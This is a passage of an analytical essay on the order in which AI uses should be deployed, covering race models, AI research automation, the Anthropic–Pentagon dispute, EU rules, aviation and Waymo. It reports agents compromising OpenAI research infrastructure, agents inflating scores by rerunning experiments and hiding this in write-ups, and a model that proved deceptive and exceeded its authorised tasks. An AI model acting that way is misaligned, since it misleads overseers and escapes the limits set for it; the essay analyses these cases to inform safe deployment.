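People already make decisions without waiting for late results, so another substitute for those results is to run the system alongside experienced people and compare their decisions, as in the shadow run for marking. A teacher could soon settle which of two marks was right, but nobody can settle a disagreement that quickly when results come late. The comparison then shows only whether the system and the people agree, which is weak evidence that the system is right if they share a misconception.

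Suppose officials and the AI each get a yes-or-no decision wrong in 10 percent of cases. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree 82 percent of the time, and about 1 percent of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If half of each side's errors instead come from a false belief they share, they will agree about 91 percent of the time, and almost 6 percent of the answers they agree on will be wrong. A gate that required 90 percent agreement would reject the first system and pass the second.

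Models trained on human writing and human ratings are quite likely to share our false beliefs, and they may also adopt those of the person using them. Jadad (2025), in *Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most*, warns that when an agreeable model echoes a decision-maker's first impression, each strengthens the other, and the error comes to light only once it is too late to undo. His evidence comes from sessions he held with seven models about three invented business ventures, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure it. Still, since it takes little effort to keep the two judgments separate, the officials should record their decisions before they see the AI's.

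Where people and the AI disagree, the organisation can choose at random whose answer to follow, and then track both groups of cases. Years later, this gives a fair comparison of people and AI on the cases where it matters who decides. It is eventually the most reliable of these methods, but its results can only inform later decisions. It also can't be used where a single wrong answer would be intolerable.

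### Judging the steps

Engineers had good reason to trust the James Webb Space Telescope before it unfolded in space, even though nobody had unfolded a telescope like it there before, because they understood each part and the plan for using them. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, uses this example to argue for supervising an AI's process instead of its outcomes. The developer splits a long task into short steps that each make sense alone, and people, or systems standing in for them, judge whether each step is the right thing to do.

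For the mathematics course, the AI might list the topics that later work depends on, then find studies of how best to teach each one, discard the weak studies, propose an order and write the lessons. Teachers could check every step this year. According to Stuhlmüller and Byun, this method works where results are unavailable, and it gives the system no outcome measure to game. One version trains a system to seek approval only for its next step, while the person approving that step looks further ahead. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that this version is now also called MONA.

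There is some evidence that judging each step of a model's work is effective. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a model trained on such judgements was much more reliable at recognising good solutions than one trained on final answers. The company also said that nobody knew how far this would extend beyond mathematics. Some steps are harder to judge than a line of algebra, which is either valid or not. For example, teachers may reasonably disagree about whether to teach ratios before percentages.

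The risk of missing a serious error also grows with the number of steps. If reviewers have a 2 percent chance of missing one in each of 20 steps, the chance that they miss none is only 67 percent. A fluent argument can mislead reviewers, and the reasoning a system writes down may not be what produced its answer. Both problems get harder as the system improves.

Stuhlmüller and Byun themselves see commercial pressure as a threat. A developer can almost always raise a given score by training the whole system at once to improve it, but this blurs the separate steps until nobody can tell what each one does. This happened in image recognition and language processing, where systems trained this way beat more structured ones. A school that buys a course with steps teachers can follow should ask the supplier to confirm, at every update, that it hasn't tuned the whole course to raise test scores.

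### Uses to keep in human hands

Sometimes no record or substitute is good enough. In their *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, offer a way to identify such cases. Since nobody yet understands models' abilities and inclinations well, they advise decision-makers to look at the setting a model works in, what it could affect and what it has permission to do. They would treat critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes settings. For each permission, they ask whether the task requires it and what the worst use of it could be. They add that malfunctions might still happen even if someone solved alignment, so good motives alone wouldn't justify handing over everything.

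Direct AI control of nuclear weapons fails on every count. Nobody can recall a missile after launch or make up for the damage, and one launch can set off others. To rule out even a one-in-a-million chance of a wrongful launch per decision, by the 3/n rule from the section on staging, the military would need 3 million clean decisions in realistic conditions. No such record exists to replay, and a capable system might well recognise when it is in an exercise. Human control has its own risks, but giving an AI the power to launch adds a new route to the worst outcome, so the military should not do it, however well the system has performed elsewhere.

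That answer should not extend to every irreversible decision, because people also make irreversible mistakes. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) describes how Waymo, a driverless taxi company, began with safety drivers on the wide, sunny streets of suburban Phoenix. By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than people have on the same roads. Nobody can undo a fatal crash, so a strict rule against irreversible uses would have barred these cars and left the driving to people, who are more dangerous drivers.

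Two differences between driving and nuclear weapons matter more than reversibility: the worst single driving error kills a few people rather than millions, and crashes happen often enough to measure their rate. Skorburg points out that today's AI agents have developed in the opposite way to Waymo's cars, with abilities far ahead of their reliability, so their makers can't simply use Waymo's record as evidence for their own agents.

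Many public decisions fall between the two. Suppose officials get 12 percent of 10,000 child-protection decisions wrong each year. They rarely learn how their cases turn out, so long experience may not have improved their judgment much. The substitutes described above suggest that an AI would be wrong in 8 percent of cases, but the true figure could be as high as 15 percent. If the AI decides 500 of the cases, the office can expect about 20 fewer mistakes than officials would make, or 15 more at worst. Families can't get back the years they lose to a mistake, whether the AI or an official makes it.

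That comparison leaves out the fact that different officials make different mistakes. A family can ask another official for a second opinion, but a second copy of the same model will probably repeat the first one's error. An office that runs such a trial should therefore keep enough independent officials to hear appeals.

By the same reasoning, if mathematics teaching in the district already fails many pupils, the district could reasonably let the AI design the course for one pupil in twenty, with teachers checking each step and testing the pupils without AI every year. Even if the pupils do well on those tests, the district shouldn't extend the course to everyone until the first group has sat the exam at sixteen.

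## Where competition breaks the order

A school district can wait five years for exam results, but the company that sells it the mathematics course may go out of business if it waits, because a rival that doesn't could sign up every other district in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman's model predicts that firms will adopt AI in the wrong order because they ignore harm to others. Competition can also make firms hurry even when they would suffer the harm themselves.

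### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ (a different μ from Acemoglu and Lensman's), and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

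A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins and succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader has 1.5 and the follower 1.2. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − 0.3, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The follower holds back only if that is at least as good:

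(1 − e)s ≥ s − 0.3, which means s ≤ 0.3/e

With e = 1, the highest safety level at which the leader still wins is therefore 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With e = 0.5, that level rises to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. A bigger lead also makes the race safer. At e = 1, a leader who is a full point ahead can take every precaution and still win.

If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level s. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams, and in that case the cut makes its AI riskier by ε. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ/(en) exceeds 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its AI riskier,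 which leads all of them to take fewer precautions.

With μ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own ability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More rivals and more enmity both tend to raise the risk here. So does knowledge, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. But adding teams can also lower the risk. If ability matters much more than corner-cutting (μ = 5), enmity (e) is 0.5, and teams know only their own ability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to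 gamble.

The teams in the model learn only about ability, so the result about knowledge doesn't necessarily count against making developers report their progress. The teams can't inspect each other's precautions, or agree to take more as long as the others do. Inspections of safeguards could make such an agreement possible, and the authors suggest that teams could coordinate to escape the race.

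The model is very simple, and Armstrong and colleagues did not fit it to data, so its percentages are not forecasts. In the model, there is one race, the winner takes everything, and precautions always slow development. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that a system may need to be safe in some ways to work at all in the real world. Another suggestion in the discussion was to add a government regulator to the model.

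Being first matters more in AI research than in selling school courses. The first company to automate research could use the faster progress to extend its lead, whereas a course supplier that arrives second can still win customers.

### AI research, the hardest use to place

AI research seems ideal for early AI deployment because many experiments return results within hours or days, and an engineer can discard a change that doesn't help. A failed experiment usually wastes only some computing time. A planner who considered only how soon errors show would put this work first, alongside software repair.

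But an experiment's score is a proxy for the real results of AI research, which are how the new model behaves when people use it and how well everyone else copes with faster progress. Those results come late, and the effects of faster progress may be impossible to reverse. Even if a company deletes a model, its researchers still know how to build another, and rivals who have seen what is possible will try to match it.

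Faster research at one organization can also disrupt staged rollouts at another. Suppose a hospital needs 120 days to test each version of a diagnostic system, and its supplier releases a new one every 140 days. If the supplier's research becomes 1.9 times as fast and releases keep pace, a new version arrives every 74 days. The hospital must then skip versions or shorten its tests, though it had no say in the supplier's research.

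OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), gives the share of delegated tasks in this work that agents finished without anyone stepping in. Between March and October, that share rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the gain may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

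The agents' abilities are uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". Agents are better at the parts of research where work can be checked quickly, as one would expect from the proposed order.

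Outside evidence suggests that even partial automation speeds up a developer. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team from the evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

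*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. The estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. The estimates do not come from a controlled experiment, and research with less clear goals may not have sped up as much.

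Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether agents could invent a training method by themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of processor time each, with no internet access. It compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen that method.

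Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of it, but its method slowed training. The figure fell to 15 percent after Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and removed gains that broke the task's rules. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Two newer models still didn't fully match the human method, even though it was probably in their training data. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they add that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

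How the agents reported their work is at least as important for sequencing. Both reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their records show that they knew this would inflate the results, yet Sol left the reruns out of its write-up and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. A score that arrives in an hour therefore can't be trusted until someone has checked how the agent got it, and the feedback delay should include the time that check takes.

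AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors, who graded the results, rejected both.

It therefore makes sense to separate the uses of agents in AI research. Early in the sequence, agents can repair research tools and watch training runs, because people can check and undo this work. Decisions to train a much larger model, change how agents are monitored, or let a model shape its successor's training belong near the end. OpenAI says that its staff still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. A developer that wants to keep this division has to enforce it, because delays in the late decisions set the developer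 back the most.

### Internal use comes before the public stages

A developer's own staff usually get a new model before anyone else. The public rollout starts later, and its early stages, with few users and close review, may never apply to internal use. Internal deployment has very few users, but its agents may work on the code that trains the next model or on the systems that monitor other agents, and outside customers won't notice if they do this badly.

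Developers also have a lot to gain from internal use. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team for three months' access to the most advanced agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that waiting for a gate would feel like a large loss. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, argues that early access to models and large computing budgets could add to a developer's lead. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* goes further, arguing that the advantage of automating first gives companies a strong incentive to take people out of the process. Both arguments are inferences from what companies stand to gain.

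OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how the company restricted internal use. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter controls. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August, it added more restrictions after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and staff could run the model only in more secure environments.

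In the following week, the computing power used for this kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI concludes that computing power restricted from one use will naturally go to other research.

This may still have made the company safer, because the other models had not shown the same hacking abilities. But it did little to slow the company's overall research. If a gate is meant to give the outside world more time, the developer also has to limit what it does with the computing power the gate frees.

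*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. He did so on the same holiday weekend that OpenAI published its figures on faster research. A team in the race model might behave this way if it disliked the risk but didn't want to be the only one to slow down, although his statement doesn't prove that this is why OpenAI carried on.

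### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A powerful customer can also push a developer towards uses that belong late in the sequence. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. The two sides later failed to agree on limits. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

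Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the sequence from the court's opinion:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and sets a deadline of 27 February |
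| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that using Claude in the department's systems is a significant supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 27 August | A federal court in California sets aside one of two legal designations against the company |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other by two votes to one |

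The Department of Defense usually applies the "supply-chain risk" label to companies it suspects of ties to adversarial governments, according to Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. In this case, it cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to change the model's safeguards and weights. It also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. An official wrote that this raised concern that the company might make its software stop working.

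Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The appeals court replied that the company shapes Claude through the training of each new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. It accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the law didn't require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed, reading the law as covering deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

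The California ruling concerned a different law. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Judge Rita Lin left the department free to stop using Claude but found that it could not widen a contract dispute by ordering other agencies to cut ties with the company or by barring contractors from unrelated business with it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the Washington case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The request was still pending then, and the department could continue to exclude Claude.

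The department was reasonably concerned about fallback capacity. An army that depends on one company's model could be in trouble if the company withdrew the model or changed its behavior, just as a benefits office could. That risk would justify keeping a second supplier ready or agreeing on a long notice period, but neither requires a supplier to accept every lawful use.

The dispute is strong evidence that a developer can lose a lot by withholding a use, but weaker evidence that rivals then drop their limits. At the end of February OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. The court record also doesn't show that the department had planned to let Claude run weapons without human control. Much of the argument was about whether the company or the government should decide which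 uses to allow.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Some developers have written the possibility of a race into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

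This reasoning works best for deliberate misuse. Suppose 100 people want an AI's help with a cyberattack, and a rival's model already helps anyone who asks. If OpenAI made its own model refuse less often, the number who could get help would still be 100.

It works badly for misaligned agents, because each company's agents add their own risk. Suppose a rival's agents have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this year and OpenAI's have a 1 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 6 percent. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until its own risk reached 4 percent, it would still be more protective than the rival, but the combined chance would rise to almost 9 percent. The condition about overall risk should therefore rule out the change, if OpenAI can estimate such risks while under pressure to keep up.

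Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, though they included a similar exception for less careful rivals. Version 3.0, from February 2026, goes further by dropping the general promise to pause. It provides for a delay if the company believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

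In the race model, a leader can take more precautions when it is further ahead, so Anthropic's condition makes some sense. But several companies could each believe they were not clearly in the lead, and then none would have to slow down. A district or hospital that relies on a supplier's safety policy should check what the policy allows if a rival moves first, and ask for notice before the supplier relaxes it.

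### What slows companies down

A poor test result can still stop a launch when companies are competing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said in September 2026 that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

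The delay may have done the company fairly little harm, however, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Holding back a public release also doesn't necessarily stop a company from using the model internally. The case shows that a leading developer will accept a delay of weeks for safety, but not that it would accept a delay of years.

Companies that sell risky products also have a competitive reason to be careful, because a reckless company can be out of the business altogether after an accident if the public can see what happened and tell who caused it. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, while Waymo, a more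 cautious rival, kept expanding.

Courts can have a similar effect on the companies that use AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was small, but a hospital or bank facing much larger claims has good reason to wait for evidence before it automates a decision. Liability works less well for harms like those of the curriculum, where a pupil would struggle to prove years later that one course had kept her out of a career.

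In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the broadest case for expecting caution. They argued that new AI methods can appear quickly but spread through the economy much more slowly, because people and organisations have to change how they work. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators, professional standards and past failures hold it back. If they are right, much of the deployment order will come about without anyone planning it.

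One of their examples is a tool from the health-software company Epic, meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed two thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. They use this to explain why hospitals are careful. But hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the tool by the time independent researchers published these results in 2021. Medicine may be slow to adopt AI on average and still adopt particular tools too soon, especially when they come with software a hospital already owns.

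Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also weakest for the two hardest cases here, military AI and AI research. They excluded military AI from their analysis because its dynamics are different. In AI research, the developer is its own customer, so it doesn't have to persuade a cautious buyer, and it can change how its staff work within months.

### How much of the pressure is proven

The best-documented pressures are those that companies and officials have described themselves. Anthropic changed its policy and cited competitors as a reason. It also made METR remove most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The Pentagon gave Anthropic its demand and deadline directly.

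There is less evidence on whether competition makes developers shorten their safety tests. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time testers got to examine new models from months to days, and that people familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient. Both explanations could be true, and the number of days doesn't show how many dangerous faults the testers missed.

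The claim that competition will push companies to hand irreversible decisions to AI, or to remove people from AI research altogether, is still an inference from their incentives. Its supporters can point to the race model and to the rapid growth in companies' internal use of agents, but agents might have spread just as fast at a company without rivals, because they save researchers so much time. Separating the two explanations would require records of how long each developer tested its models, which requirements it relaxed, and what its rivals had released shortly before, and the developers hold most of those records.

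## Rules that hold the order

A developer or supplier can afford to go slowly if its rivals have to go slowly too, and that usually takes a rule that someone outside the industry can enforce. The main instruments differ a good deal:

| Instrument | What it requires before wider use | Who can enforce it | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on real-world tests | A plan, consent and outputs that people can reverse | National authorities | The company fixes the fault, or suspends or ends the test |
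| Aviation certification | Evidence that dangerous failures are rare enough | Aviation regulators | Regulators can order repairs or ground aircraft |
| California's permits for driverless cars | Test miles in two phases and a safety case | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles | The department can narrow or revoke the permit |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Nothing, because it is advice | Nobody | Ordinary law applies |
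| Liability | Nothing, unless the law also demands insurance | Injured people, through the courts | The company pays, if it can |

### Article 60 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including marking pupils' work, deciding on welfare benefits and scoring people for credit. *Article 60* lets a company test such a system on real people before putting it on the market. One condition is that the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded".

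This rule makes reversibility a legal requirement, but only for the system's outputs. Michigan's fraud detection system might have met a literal reading of it, since officials could cancel a finding at any time. An authority that took the word "effectively" seriously would also ask how soon a wrongly accused person would get their money back.

The company must submit a test plan to the national authority that polices products on the market. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan is approved, except in countries whose law doesn't allow tacit approval. Participants must normally give informed consent, and they can leave at any time without giving a reason. Inspectors can arrive unannounced. After a serious incident, the company must immediately reduce the danger or suspend or end the test, and it must have a procedure for recalling the system promptly. It is also liable for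 any damage the test causes.

A test can last six months, plus another six if the company explains why it needs them. If results take 90 days and people join at a steady rate, the company will have results for only half of them when a six-month test ends. The limit stops a company from calling a permanent service a test, but it also prevents any such test from covering a five-year mathematics course. An authority could deal with slower harms by approving only plans that follow participants after the test ends.

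These rules might not apply to the course anyway. The Act classifies uses by purpose, not by how long their errors take to show. A system that marks pupils is therefore on the high-risk list, but one that only designs their lessons may well not be.

Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, which KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) gives as the Act's general starting date. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start the same day. Less than four weeks before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and credit. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

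The postponement gives companies a reason to hurry. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that starts selling a credit-scoring system to banks in November 2027 could keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements, while a rival that spends another three months testing would have to meet them all.

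Cars, aircraft, trains and now machinery come under separate product laws. The EU AI Act's new *Article 60a* lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in these products. It carries over most of Article 60's conditions but omits the requirement that the AI's decisions be reversible. Including it would probably have ruled out many tests, since a steering decision cannot be reversed after it causes a crash. But the requirement is missing for some of the products whose mistakes are hardest to undo. Protection in these tests depends mostly on the test plan that the company and the authority agree on.

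### Aviation goes by consequence

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) plans for AI to enter aviation in three levels, starting with the least authority. At level 1, AI assists a pilot or controller, who still makes the decisions. At level 2, people and AI work as a team. At level 3, the AI decides and acts, at first under human supervision and eventually without it.

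The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends moving in increments in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), so that experience with lower-risk uses can inform riskier ones. The FAA also separates AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps learning in service. This distinction matters for any approval gate, because a system that keeps learning may behave differently a month after a regulator approves it.

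Certification is the binding step, since neither roadmap is law. In a large airliner, a system failure that could cause a catastrophic crash must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. By the 3/n rule, showing this from experience alone would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. Engineers instead analyse each part of the design, add backups and show that no single fault can bring the aircraft down. That is hard to do for a neural network, because nobody can trace each piece of its behaviour to a written requirement.

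The standard of proof therefore determines much of the order in which AI is deployed. An AI that suggests a route to a pilot can be deployed on weaker evidence than one that lands the plane, and nobody yet has the evidence for an AI that flies passengers without a pilot. In Europe the existing aviation authorities stay in charge. According to the European Union's official text of the July amendments, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules, without interfering with the sector's own enforcement.

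### California's permits and Waymo's freeways

California has approved driverless cars in stages, through a series of permits. In October 2018 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave Waymo the state's first permit to test without a safety driver, as Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) reported. The DMV later issued permits for commercial service to Waymo and Cruise (California DMV, 2021). In November 2025 it greatly enlarged the area where Waymo could operate, according to CBS News, and Waymo began offering the public freeway rides that month.

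The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules in force since April. A company must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to offer a commercial service. It must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. It also needs a safety case, which is a written, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that seven kinds of change, such as a different level of automation, require a modified permit and more test miles.

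Driving 50,000 miles is a weak test of safety. Waymo's safety page reports an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers, or 841 fewer crashes over 270 million driverless miles. This implies about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance, or 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles. A company that drove 50,000 miles without an injury crash would have ruled out only rates above 60 per million, about 16 times the human rate. It would need almost 800,000 miles without one to rule out the human rate. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case and the reports that companies file after launch.

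Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about 3 such crashes instead of about 58. Counts this small are sensitive to chance, so the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85 and 99 percent, which would still be a very large gain.

However, these figures are of little use for judging freeway driving. An earlier version of Waymo's page states that the human benchmarks are for surface streets, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars' record comes from urban roads mapped in advance.

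On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A driver also filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on another freeway. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo replied that nobody was hurt at the Route 101 site and that there were no collisions.

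The DMV's freeway ban on Waymo covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, so the DMV has in effect returned it to the first phase for freeways only. To resume driverless freeway driving, the company must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the order did not apply. According to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), it had offered them in five areas in all, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

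The DMV acted six days after the Route 101 incident, which is fast for a regulator. Other drivers and the police could see the errors, so the DMV didn't depend on the company to report them. It could also restrict service on one kind of road without shutting down the rest, and passengers had other ways to travel. If its only options had been to revoke the permit or do nothing, the DMV might well have waited until someone got hurt.

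The case also shows that gates can miss faults. Waymo's cars had driven on California's freeways for years before the public could ride in them there, and the fault still occurred. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that this was the company's second freeway halt of the year, so the cars had already returned once before the problem was solved. Before lifting a restriction, a regulator should ask for evidence from the situations that caused it, such as a few hundred staged road closures, because more ordinary driving would include very few of them.

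### Singapore's advice on agents

For AI agents, the official document closest to the sequencing proposal is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It advises organisations to consider how reversible an agent's actions are when they decide where to use it, and to have a person approve irreversible steps, such as permanently deleting data. It also recommends a gradual rollout that at first limits who can use the agent and which tools and systems it can reach.

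The framework is not legally binding. A company that ignored it would still be responsible for its agents under ordinary law, but no official could stop the rollout because the company skipped a stage. The framework is most useful as a checklist, and a buyer can give it legal force by writing its steps into a contract. Utah's contract with Nolla similarly required the company to follow a staged protocol.

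### Liability and insurance

Liability can make a company wait if the company expects to pay for harms that appear late, though it doesn't set an order by itself. The company will have to pay only if injured people can show what caused the harm, the law still lets them sue, and the company still has the money.

Suppose a company worth $50 million sells a system that has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the company can't pay more than the $50 million it has, so its own expected payment is at most $500,000. It therefore has reason to consider only a twentieth of the risk.

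Compulsory insurance can close part of that gap. An insurer that covered the full $1 billion would charge at least $10 million, so the company would have to pay now for a loss that might come years later. The insurer might also offer a lower premium to a company that widened deployment in stages. California requires makers of driverless cars to prove that they can pay damages, through insurance, their own funds or a bond. But an insurer has little to base a price on when the harm is new and rare. Many liability policies also pay only for claims made while the policy is running, so a supplier that let its cover lapse would be uninsured by the time pupils sat their exams.

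Some late harms are easier to bring to court than others. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and allows up to 25 years to claim for physical injuries that are slow to appear. It would help a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic system but not someone who learned too little mathematics, because a poor education isn't a kind of damage it covers.

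### Objections to holding the order by law

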